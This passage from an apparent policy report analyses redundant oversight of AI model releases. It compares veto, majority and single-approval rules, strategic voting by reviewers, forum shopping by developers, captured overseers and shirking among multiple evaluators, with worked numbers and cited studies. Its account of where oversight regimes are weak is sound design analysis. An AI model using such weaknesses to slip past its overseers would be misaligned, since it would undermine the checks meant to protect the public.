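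With two overseers from the table, a hierarchy lets through 4% of dangerous systems and blocks 19% of safe ones, while a polyarchy lets through 36% and blocks 1%. Either rule releases the systems that both overseers approve and blocks those that both reject, so the choice matters only when the overseers disagree. In the batch of 1,000, they would disagree on about 181 systems, of which about 3 (roughly 1 in 57) would be dangerous.

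The rules also differ in how much work they create. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weighed the gains from more extensive evaluation against its costs to find the best size for each kind of organisation and the best level of consensus for a committee. In a hierarchy, the second overseer must review the 893 systems in the same batch of 1,000 that the first approved, whereas in a polyarchy it reviews only the 107 that the first rejected. An understaffed agency could find the permissive arrangement attractive for that reason alone.

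### Serial and parallel review at NASA

A second valve on a water pipe can be a backup in two senses. If the valves sit one after the other, either can shut off the water, but the house also loses water if either jams shut. If they sit on parallel branches, water still reaches the house when one jams shut, but both must close to stop the flow. The choice of arrangement depends on whether it is worse to be unable to stop the water or to lose the supply.

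Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, applied this distinction to public agencies by extending Landau's theory of redundancy to cover both kinds of error. A space agency can launch a shuttle that should have stayed on the ground, or ground one that would have flown safely. Serial review, where every office must agree to a launch, makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Parallel review, where one office's agreement is enough, does the reverse. Heimann then used the theory to study NASA's behaviour before and after it lost Challenger in 1986.

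Which error an agency prefers to risk also depends on who is complaining. Heimann compared NASA with the Food and Drug Administration, particularly its handling of new AIDS drugs, in *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies*. Politicians tell such agencies not to delay important advances and also to prevent major accidents. These demands favour opposite decision rules. In *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* (2005), he described organisations trapped in "cycles of failure." An agency could fall into such a cycle, for example, by adding vetoes after a disaster and then quietly weakening them during the years when the only visible mistakes are delays.

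Designers can also combine the two forms. Suppose two offices each employ two reviewers from the earlier table. If either reviewer can clear a system for their office, but both offices must clear it before release, 13.0% of dangerous systems get through and 2.0% of safe ones are blocked. If each office instead requires both of its reviewers to agree, but one office's clearance is enough for release, 7.8% of dangerous systems get through and 3.6% of safe ones are blocked. Both arrangements make fewer errors of each kind than a single overseer, whereas giving all four reviewers a veto would block 34% of safe systems. A right of appeal inside a regulator works like the first arrangement, because a developer refused by one reviewer gets a second hearing but still needs the other office's clearance.

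### How a veto can weaken each vote

So far we have assumed that each overseer votes on what it found, whatever the rule. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer challenged that assumption for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In their model, a unanimity requirement, which most people expect to protect innocent defendants, can make wrongful convictions more likely because strategic jurors stop voting on their own evidence.

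The same reasoning applies to a reviewer on a panel of three that must approve a model unanimously before its release. Her vote changes the outcome only if both colleagues approve, since a refusal from either blocks the release. She should therefore ask how likely the model is to be safe, given her own test result and assuming both colleagues approve.

Suppose half of all models are safe, so the odds of safety before testing are 1 to 1. Three reviewers each run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the model is safe or dangerous, and each sees only her own result. A good result multiplies the odds of safety by 4, because a safe model is four times as likely as a dangerous one to produce it, and a bad result divides them by 4. Now suppose one reviewer gets a bad result but both her colleagues approve. If they approve only after good results, their approvals raise the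 odds to 16 to 1 and her bad result lowers them to 4 to 1, so she should still put the chance of safety at 80%.

If she thinks a wrongful refusal is as bad as a wrongful release, she should approve. But her colleagues can reason the same way, and once they do, she learns less from their approvals. In the model's equilibrium, reviewers with bad results approve just often enough that none of them would gain by voting differently. With three reviewers, they do so 2 times in 7. The table applies this method to panels of different sizes.

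| Reviewers, all of whom must approve | Dangerous models that get through if all vote on their own results | The same, with strategic voting | Safe models blocked, with strategic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.9% | 37.0% |
| 12 | almost none | 13.9% | 37.2% |

In this example, adding a third reviewer to a panel of two nearly doubles the number of dangerous models that get through, even though the reviewers are as able and hard-working as before. With twelve reviewers, one who gets a bad result approves the model anyway about four times in five. Twelve reviewers still let through fewer dangerous models than one does, so the harm comes from adding vetoes to a panel that already has two.

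The surer a reviewer needs to be, the more approving colleagues it takes for her to approve a model despite her own bad result. Suppose she approves only models that are at least 95% likely to be safe. If three colleagues approve, her bad result leaves the odds of safety at 16 to 1, or 94%, so she still refuses. A fourth approval raises the odds to 64 to 1, and she approves. If nine in ten models are safe to begin with, two approving colleagues are enough.

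### Objections from debate and retrials

Feddersen and Pesendorfer simplify by assuming that jurors want the same thing, know how accurate the evidence is, and get separate pieces of it. They also assume that jurors can't discuss the evidence before they vote, and that a single vote against conviction acquits the defendant. Some of these assumptions usually fail for AI overseers. An evaluator may publish its tests, and a regulator may fear blame for a bad approval much more than for a refusal.

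Peter Coughlan responded to the model in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997). In many real trials, the jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict. A split jury leads to a mistrial, so a juror who holds out doesn't free the defendant, because prosecutors can try the case again. Coughlan showed that if mistrials are possible or jurors can communicate, honest voting is an equilibrium under general conditions. When jurors vote honestly in these settings, unanimity leads to fewer trial errors than any other rule.

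This suggests how to protect an overseer's veto. If a refusal leads to more testing instead of a final ban, a reviewer with a worrying result has less reason to dismiss it. If the reviewers can read one another's results before voting, she doesn't have to guess what their approvals mean.

Communication is a weaker remedy when the overseers want different things. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006), David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen found that when a committee debates before voting, unanimity can support complete honesty in the debate only if everyone knows that all the members always share the same preferences. A regulator that fears a disaster and an auditor that hopes the developer will hire it again have different preferences, so each has some reason to slant what it tells the other.

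How strong a piece of evidence can be also matters. Martinelli (1998) and a co-author replaced the model's two possible signals with a full range, from faint to very strong. They still found a condition under which unanimity is biased toward convicting the innocent, so the problem doesn't depend on having only two signals. But two approvals that multiply the odds of safety by 16 would hardly reassure a reviewer who has watched a model carry out a working cyberattack. Vetoes are most vulnerable when the warning is a troubling score that might be a fluke, which is common in AI testing.

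### What people did in experiments

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), by Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, tested the theory on laboratory subjects in groups of three or six. Each subject received private information about which of two states, representing guilt and innocence, was true. The experimenters varied whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether the group could deliberate before voting.

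Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects with evidence of innocence voted to convict anyway, roughly as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. For the groups that didn't deliberate, Guarnaschelli and her colleagues could explain both findings with a model in which people tend to choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, such mistakes tend to prevent convictions, because one stray vote to acquit is enough to block a conviction.

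Real reviewers aren't told exactly how accurate their evidence is. *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015) reports an experiment in which subjects weren't told either, and they still voted strategically, much as in earlier experiments. An AI evaluator without a good estimate of a test's reliability could therefore still be swayed by the thought that everyone else must have approved.

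Letting group members talk before voting made a large difference in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011). The experiment compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity, in groups with shared interests and in groups with conflicting ones. The voting rules produced clearly different outcomes when members could not talk. Discussion reduced those differences and improved decisions under every rule. These results are more encouraging than Austen-Smith and Feddersen's theory, since talking helped even when interests conflicted.

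These experiments support keeping the veto where a miss would be catastrophic, and letting overseers compare evidence before deciding whether to veto. But a reviewer who reads a colleague's reassuring report first may look less hard, leaving the panel with fewer than three independent checks. Overseers can avoid this by recording their own findings before they see anyone else's. The laboratory groups faced small, well-defined problems, and no member's budget or reputation depended on the developer's goodwill.

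### Which rule AI developers face

As of December 2026, no American developer needs an overseer's approval to release a frontier model, and most evaluators can only advise. Another adviser therefore adds a check only to the extent that the developer listens.

Suppose a developer's own team has the rates used earlier, catching 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly rejecting 10% of safe ones. An equally good outside evaluator with a veto would reduce the share of dangerous systems released from 20% to 4%. If the evaluator can only advise and the developer heeds half of its warnings, 12% get through. The advisory arrangement also blocks fewer safe systems, 14.5% instead of 19%. A developer might do better than this by investigating each warning and heeding the correct ones. It might also ignore the warnings that would cost it the most money to heed.

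If several countries required approval before a company could sell access to a model, a worldwide launch would need every regulator to agree. Any regulator that refused would keep the model out of its own country. Many companies would rather build one version than a different one for each market, so the strictest large regulator could end up shaping the product that everyone gets.

Publishing a model's weights reverses this, because people anywhere can then copy them and run the model on their own computers. A country can forbid its residents to use the files, but it can't easily keep the files out. If a single jurisdiction allows publication, the model is available everywhere, so one approval is enough worldwide even if each country thinks of its own regulator as having a veto. With ten independent regulators who each catch 80% of dangerous models, there is an 89% chance that at least one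 would let a given dangerous model through, and adding an eleventh would raise that chance.

Selling only through an online service leaves part of the problem, because someone in a permissive country could still use a hosted model to attack computers in a strict one. The refusal protects the strict country's own market but does little to protect it against harm from outside.

### Forum shopping and the unilateralist's curse

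Forum shopping means choosing the overseer most likely to say yes. A developer can do this by moving its launch to a friendlier jurisdiction or hiring a different auditor. Suppose three auditors would catch 90%, 80% and 50% of dangerous systems. If the developer may pick only one and knows their reputations, it picks the third, so the two better auditors catch nothing and half of its dangerous systems get through. If it can also try the others after a refusal, 64% get through, because the better auditors only give it extra chances to pass.

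To keep developers from trying auditors until one approves, a regulator could assign auditors at random or require developers to disclose earlier refusals. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has similar rules for the private bodies that certify medical devices. A manufacturer may not apply to two of them at once for the same assessment, and must tell a new one about any earlier refusal. An auditor who knows about an earlier refusal is no longer making an independent check, but disclosure is probably still worthwhile when one approval would otherwise be enough.

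A dangerous release can also happen when nobody looks for a lenient overseer. Imagine that ten laboratories hold the same dangerous model. They all want to do good, and each has a 1 in 5 chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. There is again an 89% chance that at least one publishes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two co-authors called this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides, and in a larger group that member is likely to be further from the truth.

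The reasoning that weakens a veto can help when one approval is enough, because a reviewer's approval then changes the outcome only if everyone else has refused. In the panel of three, with even odds of safety and tests that are right 80% of the time, a reviewer with a good result whose two colleagues have refused should put the chance of safety at only 20%. A laboratory that thought this way would hold back when it noticed that others with the same model hadn't published it. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a similar deference to the group. This deference relies on goodwill, however, and a government that wants to attract AI companies may have little interest in asking why its neighbours refused.

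### One captured overseer

The rules also differ in how badly they fail when an overseer stops doing its job. Suppose one of three overseers comes under the industry's influence and approves everything, while the other two keep the rates in the first table. With conjunctive approval, 4% of dangerous systems get through, the same as if there were only two overseers. With majority rule, 36% do, and with disjunctive approval, all of them do.

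An overseer that refuses everything, perhaps to please a rival company or a hostile politician, does the most damage when all three overseers must approve, because nothing is released. Under majority rule, the other two must then both approve, which lets through 4% of dangerous systems and blocks 19% of safe ones. Majority rule is the only one of the three rules that still works in both cases.

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, define an agent as responsible for a harm if, at some point before it occurred, the agent had a course of action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A decision process has "k-oversight" if every harmful outcome has at least *k* responsible agents.

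Mohsen and Naumov give an example with three lakes and six factories, which discharge one after another, each into one of two lakes. Four loads of pollutant kill the fish in a lake. If one AI agent controls all six factories, it alone is responsible when fish die. If three agents control two factories each, in the arrangement they describe, then whenever fish die, two agents could have prevented it. They show that two agents with three factories each can achieve the same result. In general, they prove that whenever *k*-oversight is possible, *k* agents are enough to provide it. They also give an efficient procedure for finding out whether it is possible and how to divide the decisions.

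Requiring all three overseers to approve meets this standard, since each could have stopped a dangerous release by refusing. Under a two-out-of-three rule, nobody may be responsible. If the first two overseers to vote both approve, each can say that the other two might have outvoted its refusal. The same problem arises when one approval is enough. This is a good reason to give a veto to any overseer the public expects to hold accountable.

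However, the definition only requires that overseers have the power to refuse, and leaves out whether they know when to use it. Three overseers who approve everything without reading it would still provide three-oversight, because each could have refused. An official using the idea would have to check separately that the overseers can recognise danger.

### Delay, deadlock and silence

In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues modelled a committee that can keep gathering information until enough members vote for one option. Rules closer to unanimity led to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Majority rule was more vulnerable to impatient members, because they needed fewer allies to end the discussion early.

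Suppose three overseers start at the same time and take 30 days each on average, with finishing times that vary as widely as queueing models often assume. On average, the first answer arrives after 10 days, the second after 25 and the last after 55. A developer that needs all three answers would therefore wait more than five times as long as one that needs only the first. If the overseers worked one after another, getting all three answers would take 90 days on average.

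Waiting for every overseer to agree can be unsafe. If a new version of a model fixes a security flaw, users keep running the flawed version until the last overseer signs off. A sensible rule could require one approval for a narrow repair and every overseer's approval for a new capability. The hard part would be stopping developers from describing new capabilities as repairs.

When reviews have deadlines, someone also has to decide whether an overseer's silence counts as consent or refusal. Suppose each of three overseers has a veto but finishes only 70% of its reviews in time. If silence counts as consent, 8.5% of dangerous systems get through, compared with 0.8% if every review were finished on time. If silence counts as refusal, only 0.3% get through, but the overseers block 75% of safe systems, mostly because of the backlog. Treating silence as consent also gives developers a reason to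 flood a regulator with paperwork near the deadline, while treating it as refusal gives them a reason to lobby for more funding for the regulator.

An overseer that can stop a release by itself could also use its veto to demand something unrelated to safety, such as a local data centre, and the developer may find it easier to agree than to argue. Requiring overseers to give written reasons for a veto, which a court or an appeals panel can review, would make such demands harder.

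Withdrawing a model that is already in use needs its own rule, because the same voting requirement then has the opposite effect. If all three overseers must agree before a company withdraws a model, any one of them can keep it running. If each detects 80% of dangers, they would withdraw a newly dangerous model only 51% of the time. If any one of them could order a withdrawal, they would catch it 99% of the time, but they would also withdraw 27% of safe models because of false alarms. Letting any one overseer order a temporary pause, with a majority needed to extend it, would catch most dangers early and limit the interruption from a false alarm to a few days.

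## Estimating how far effort falls when others also check

The voting-rule calculations left out shirking because they assumed that each overseer had the same detection rate whether it worked alone or alongside others. Someone who wants to add an overseer therefore needs to know how much each existing one catches now and how much it would catch once another was added. Nobody can look up the second figure in advance, but the theory of shirking shows how large a drop would matter and what makes a large drop likely.

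### Sagan's guards and Bunn's reply

Sagan quantified shirking with a simple model of guards at a nuclear site, which Bunn restates in his reply. A guard working alone is 75% effective, which we can read as stopping 75% of attacks. Each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points because they all rely on one another. With *n* guards, each is effective with probability 0.75 − 0.15(*n* − 1), and an attack succeeds only if every guard fails.

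With two guards, each stops 60% of attacks and misses 40%. Both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so the pair stops 84%. With three, each stops 45%, all three miss 0.55³ = 16.6%, and together they stop just over 83%. With four, each stops 30%, and 0.7⁴ = 24% of attacks get through. With six, none of the guards stops any attacks.

Bunn kept the 15% but multiplied instead of subtracting, so each added guard leaves the others with 85% of their previous effectiveness. The second guard still lowers the first's effectiveness by about 11 percentage points, but later losses shrink because each is 15% of a smaller number. He drew another curve with a multiplier of 0.95, and a third in which guards at first improve one another. In the third, a lone guard stops only 10% of attacks. Each added guard raises individual effectiveness by 20% until there are ten guards, and each one after that lowers it by 5%.

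| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 | Bunn: grow, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | almost 100% | 99% |

The 0.85 curve peaks at five guards and then falls slowly, without collapsing as Sagan's does. Adding guards still backfires eventually under Bunn's change, but later: under his formula, fourteen guards stop slightly fewer attacks than one. With the 0.95 multiplier, the total stays close to 100% well past fifteen guards, where his chart ends.

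Bunn thought multiplication was more plausible because many sites worldwide have large guard forces, so the people who run them evidently don't believe that effectiveness falls to zero after a handful of guards. This is evidence against a total collapse, but it is weaker evidence against milder losses, because attacks are so rare that a site could employ several useless guards for decades without noticing.

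Bunn pointed out that having more colleagues might also make guards work harder. The American guards who talked of running from an attack expected their colleagues to run too, so a stronger force could persuade them all to stay. A larger force can also apply a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. Russia requires three people in the forces that guard its nuclear weapons.

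How additional guards affect each guard's effort depends largely on whether one success is enough. Each added guard makes the others' effort matter less if any one of them can stop the attack, but more if stopping it takes several. AI oversight includes both kinds of work. One good test can reveal that a model will help someone build a weapon, so a second tester makes the first less necessary. But persuading a reluctant developer to delay a release may take several organizations, and an evaluator that expected the developer to ignore a lone warning might try harder if it had allies.

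Bunn also objected that the percentages on the curves mean little unless the threat is specified. A force that easily beats three attackers may lose to ten, so guards who add nothing against the small group could be decisive against the large one. A curve that has flattened for one threat may therefore still be rising for another. A second evaluator might likewise be useless for a danger that any competent tester would find, but valuable for one that is well hidden in a model.

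Bunn thought security exercises could supply some of the data needed to tell which curve is right, and he warned that its shape might differ between types of facility, countries and organisational cultures. His question for anyone enlarging a force was, "is there an elbow in the curve, and are we there yet?"

Ghaffarzadegan's later simulation doesn't settle this, because he also had to assume a curve. He assumed that guards work at 70% of full effectiveness when there are 1.2 times as many as normal, and at 55% when there are twice as many or more. Where ten guards are normal, twelve would do the work of 8.4 and twenty the work of 11. He found that shirking alone wastes effort but doesn't backfire. That finding would hold with other figures, as long as effectiveness levels off above zero and managers keep hiring until security recovers. A government that added a single agency and then stopped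 could, like the employer of twelve guards, be left with less security than before.

### How much shirking it takes to do harm

A decision-maker can find the danger point without knowing the whole curve. Suppose an overseer working alone catches a fraction *p* of dangers, and each of two overseers working together catches *q*. If their errors are independent and either can block a system, the pair misses (1 − *q*)². That is an improvement only if (1 − *q*)² is less than 1 − *p*, which means

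*q* > 1 − √(1 − *p*).

For Sagan's guard, *p* is 0.75 and the square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so *q* must be above 0.5. Each guard can lose up to a third of their effectiveness before the pair does worse than one guard alone.

| One overseer alone catches | Each of two must catch more than | Share of its detection rate each can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 41% |
| 75% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 68% | 24% |
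| 99% | 90% | 9% |

Adding a second evaluator can more easily lower reliability when the first is very good than when it is mediocre. If one evaluator working alone catches 99% of some danger, adding a second makes detection worse overall as soon as both slip below 90%, a drop that would be hard to notice from outside.

A new body is often weaker than the old one. In that case, adding it improves reliability only if the product of the two miss rates is smaller than the old body's original miss rate. Suppose the existing overseer's catch rate falls from 75% to 60%, so it misses 40% of dangers. To bring the combined miss rate below 25%, the new body must catch more than 37.5% of the dangers it reviews. If it catches only 30%, the pair will catch 72%, three points less than the existing overseer caught alone.

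The same method works for later additions. Sagan's two guards together miss 16% of attacks, so a third helps only if the cube of each guard's new miss rate is below 0.16, which means each must stop more than 45.7% of attacks. In his model each stops 45%, so adding the third guard lowers the share of attacks stopped by less than a percentage point, and assuming 46% instead would have made the addition helpful.

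Shirking can make an overseer not worth its cost even when adding one still improves reliability. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, work out when a military planner should pay for a second unit. Suppose success is worth *V*, each unit succeeds with probability *p*, and a unit costs *C*. The second unit matters only when the first fails and it succeeds, so it is worth buying if *p*(1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *C*. With *p* at 0.75, the second unit adds 18.75% of *V*. If adding it causes both units to slip to 60%, as Sagan assumed, the chance of success rises only from 75% to 84%, a gain of 9% of *V*. An office that costs 10% of *V* would then no longer be worth buying.

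### Why a conscientious body might hold back

People can shirk without being lazy. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described a game in which everyone wants a job done, one person is enough to do it, and each would rather someone else did it. He related the game to the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists had found among bystanders to emergencies.

Suppose each of *N* overseers can carry out a review that takes effort worth *c*, and each gains *b* if anyone catches the danger, with *b* larger than *c*. An overseer that reviews gets *b* − *c* for certain. One that abstains gets *b* unless all the others abstain too. If each overseer abstains with probability *a*, abstaining is worth *b*(1 − *a*ᴺ⁻¹) on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all behave alike and none would gain by changing, the two options must be worth the same, so *a*ᴺ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. Each overseer therefore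 abstains with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)), and nobody reviews with probability (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

The table assumes that a review costs a fifth of what the overseer gains from it. The third column also assumes, as Diekmann does, that a single review always works. The fourth changes the game so that a review catches only 75% of dangers. A less reliable review is worth less, so *c*/*b* in the formula for the total becomes *c*/(0.75*b*).

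| Overseers | Chance that each abstains, if reviews always work | Danger missed, if reviews always work | Danger missed, if reviews catch 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 7% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 19% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 23% |

If reviews always work, each added overseer makes things worse, and total failure rises towards 20%. This is weak evidence against redundancy, because one overseer already catches everything in this game and redundancy has no purpose. Once reviews can fail, a second overseer cuts misses from 25% to 7%. A third doubles that rate, but it would take more than twenty overseers to do worse than one.

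Free-riding doesn't benefit the free-riders because, as Diekmann pointed out, each player in equilibrium expects to gain no more than it could have secured by acting every time. Unlike in most social traps, shirking isn't always the better choice, and an overseer that knew the others had skipped a review would do it. The failures happen because the overseers don't know what the others are doing. Diekmann found that the question of what a rational player should do has a definite answer only when the players can talk freely.

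### Assigning the work

The game has other equilibria, in which exactly one overseer acts and the rest do nothing. These require some way to settle who acts, such as assigning the duty to a specific overseer. If a law requires the New York office to investigate a certain kind of incident, the office knows that nobody else will, and it prefers acting to letting the danger through. If reviews always work, the chance that all ten overseers fail drops from 17% to zero.

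But naming a single overseer produces only one review. If a review catches 75% of dangers, that leaves 25% uncaught, which is worse than the 7% that two overseers miss when nobody has assigned the work. To keep the benefit of redundancy, each overseer needs its own duty to do a full review. Two full reviews would miss 6.25%.

The second overseer will skip its review unless someone checks. Once the first overseer has done its review, a second raises the chance of catching the danger by 0.75 × 0.25, or 18.75 percentage points. That is worth 0.1875*b* to the second overseer, slightly less than the 0.2*b* it costs. The calculation is the same as Blanken and Lepore's, except that an agency counts only its own gain, while a planner should count everyone's. If the public has ten times as much at stake as the agency, the second review is worth about nine times its cost, but an unchecked agency will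 still skip it.

Raising the stakes for each overseer makes failure less likely. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) drew the odd conclusion that greater damage from failure makes it more likely that somebody acts. If the effort of a review fell from a fifth of *b* to a fiftieth, ten overseers would fail 1.3% of the time instead of 17%. A penalty for missed dangers would have the same effect as greater damage, without making the danger itself worse.

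Splitting the blame has the opposite effect. Suppose overseers who miss a danger share a fixed loss of reputation equally, so each of two loses half as much as one would alone. In the original game, oversight then fails 16% of the time with two overseers and 46% with three. With five, each overseer's share of the blame is no greater than the effort of a review, so nobody does one. A public inquiry that blames "the system" for a disaster may be accurate, but it gives overseers less reason to work hard next time.

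Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, found that the chance that nobody offers to do a task rises with the size of the group, even when only one of those who offer has to perform it. By contrast, *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) examined a game in which each additional volunteer reduces the burden on the others. If that burden is small enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to get the job done. Overseers that share testing equipment or split a long review might fit this description better than overseers that each repeat the whole review.

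The symmetric game also treats all overseers as equally able. Diekmann later found that when they differ, adding players does not necessarily make success less likely. But the model then implies, strangely, that an overseer who can review with less effort abstains more often. Suppose the effort of a review is equivalent to a tenth of *b* for a specialist and four-tenths for a generalist. The generalist will review only if the specialist is likely enough to abstain, so in equilibrium the specialist abstains 40% of the time and the generalist 10%. Diekmann doubted that real people behave like this, which is a reason to treat the table as an illustration of a motive rather than a forecast.

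### Choosing how hard to look

Real overseers usually decide how many tests to run and how many days to spend, rather than choosing between a full review and none. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, built a model on Sagan's argument in which each member of a team picks a miss rate, with a lower rate requiring more effort, and is punished if a fault gets past the whole team. In this model, each member always does less as the team grows. Whether the team as a whole gets worse at catching faults depends on how the burden of checking rises as the miss rate falls.

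Cheng states the condition as an elasticity. It describes how the effort needed to halve an overseer's miss rate changes with each successive halving. If each halving takes more effort than the one before, a larger team is more reliable. If each takes the same effort, everyone relaxes by exactly enough to cancel the benefit of the extra member. If each takes less effort, a larger team is less reliable.

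Suppose the effort needed to achieve a miss rate *m* is proportional to 1/*m* − 1, so that each halving takes about twice as much effort as the last, and suppose an overseer working alone would choose to miss 25%. In a pair, each misses about 40% and 16% gets past both, which matches Sagan's figures for two guards. In a team of three, each misses 50% and 12.5% gets past all of them, so the team's reliability keeps improving, whereas in Sagan's figures it begins to fall with the third guard. However many overseers join, at least 6.25% gets past them all, the same share that would get past two who didn't shirk.

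In a lot of checking work, the obvious faults turn up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. If that is true of AI testing, Cheng's model suggests that adding overseers would improve reliability less than expected but would not reduce it. The exception would be work that takes a lot of effort to start, such as learning how an unfamiliar model behaves. An overseer that can no longer justify that initial effort may drop from a thorough review to almost nothing.

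### When findings leak

Overseers often learn from one another, and Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, showed how this can reduce their effort. In his model, two legislative committees each decide whether to pay for an audit of a government agency, and both learn whatever either one discovers. Although the committees agree on what the agency should do, they can audit too little because each ignores the benefit of its audit to the other.

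Better audit methods can make oversight less reliable. Suppose, to simplify Gailmard's model, that a successful audit is worth 1 to each committee and an audit costs 0.2. If audits succeed 70% of the time, a second one adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, slightly more than its cost, so both committees audit and the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%. If a better method succeeds 75% of the time, a second audit adds only 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so one committee stops and the chance of success falls to 75%. Although they save the cost of one audit, the two committees are worse off in total than they were with the poorer method.

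Something similar could happen when an AI evaluator publishes a better test and its full results. Keeping the results secret would be a poor remedy, since other overseers need them to judge an AI model. Gailmard's model also includes benefits that only the auditing committee receives, such as favourable press coverage. This suggests that giving overseers more of the credit for what they discover would leave them less reason to wait for someone else to check.

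Some evidence from the U.S. federal government suggests that dividing oversight weakens it. Clinton et al. (2014) found that when more committees oversee an agency, Congress has less influence than the president over the agency's policy. Free-riding would explain this, but so would committees making conflicting demands on the agency.

### Rivals or free-riders

Bendor, whose brake example introduced the multiplication rule, studied public transport to see whether overlapping agencies are worth having. *Redundancy in Public Transit*, the study behind his book, covers three American cities or regions. In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate bus and rail operators served overlapping routes. Two long strikes stopped the buses, and mechanical faults and labour disputes disrupted the trains. But the two operators were almost completely independent, so a breakdown at one didn't impair the other,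 and together they were more reliable than either alone.

Around Minneapolis and St. Paul, two agencies promoted rival plans for a transit system. Their dispute exposed choices that a single planner might have made quietly, and neither had imagined the final design at the start. The rivalry also turned personal, and the study recommended formal rules of procedure to contain it. Washington, D.C., by contrast, had put its buses and trains under one organisation. Its service was more reliable than expected, largely because of a conservative technical design, although managers neglected the buses for years while they finished the railway.

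Three cases can't establish a general rule, and shirking is easier to see in transport than in safety review. Passengers notice at once when a bus doesn't come, and an operator that left its work to a rival would lose them. When an overseer skims a report, hardly anyone can tell before a danger gets through, and usually not afterward either.

Blanken and Lepore argue that competition can help precisely when a superior can't measure effort but can compare results. In their example, the US government set up the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory to compete directly with Los Alamos. When the navy wanted a small one-megaton warhead for its Polaris missile, Los Alamos representatives said it couldn't be done. Edward Teller promised that Livermore would deliver it in five years. The navy tested the missile in May 1962. Officials who couldn't judge the physics could still see which laboratory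 had produced a weapon.

An overseer has no physical product, such as a warhead, to show its superiors. If they rank overseers by the number of dangers reported, an overseer can win most easily by reporting more safe systems as dangerous. A useful contest would need either cases where the judge already knows the answer or two overseers reviewing the same system separately, so that each one's findings can reveal what the other missed.

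*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models both free-riding and conflicting aims. A politician chooses how many agencies will handle a task, and the agencies choose their policies or how hard to work. Redundancy can help when the agencies' preferences differ from the politician's. It helps less if even one agency wants roughly what she wants, and several agencies can then achieve less than one because each leaves the work to the others. For AI, this gives more support to adding a second body when the existing one has a reason to approve too much, such as an auditor that depends on the developer's fees, than when the existing one is a regulator already committed to finding the danger.

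Ting also found that a politician may not need a duplicate agency if she can take the task away from an agency that performs badly. An AI regulator that could lose its powers to another office might work as hard as one that already had a rival. But when a developer hires its own auditor, the developer holds the threat of replacement, and the auditor may fear being replaced more than missing a problem.

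## Measuring shirking among people who check the same work

Theory can show how much shirking would matter, but measuring how much people shirk requires observation. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, starting with bystanders rather than inspectors.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané put students alone in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

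Darley and Latané measured one listener at a time, so their experiment doesn't prove that a victim is worse off in a crowd, though people often cite it as proof. A lone listener helped 85% of the time. If two listeners each help 62% of the time and decide independently, at least one helps 86% of the time. With five listeners at 31% each, the figure is 84%. On these numbers, the extra listeners made almost no difference to the victim. This matches the middle case in Cheng's model, where everyone relaxes just enough to cancel the benefit of the extra member.

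In a 2011 meta-analysis, *The Bystander-Effect*, Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, such as those with an attacker present. Among the reasons they suggested are that danger is easier to recognise and that other bystanders can offer physical support, much as Bunn expected guards to stand their ground in a larger force.

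In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues studied CCTV recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. This is consistent with Darley and Latané, because the chance that someone helps can rise even if each person becomes less likely to help. Someone deciding whether to add an overseer should care mainly about how the group performs.

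A street fight is also hard to miss, while an overseer usually has to look for problems. Experiments on inspectors and control-room operators are therefore a closer comparison.

### Sharing a monitoring task

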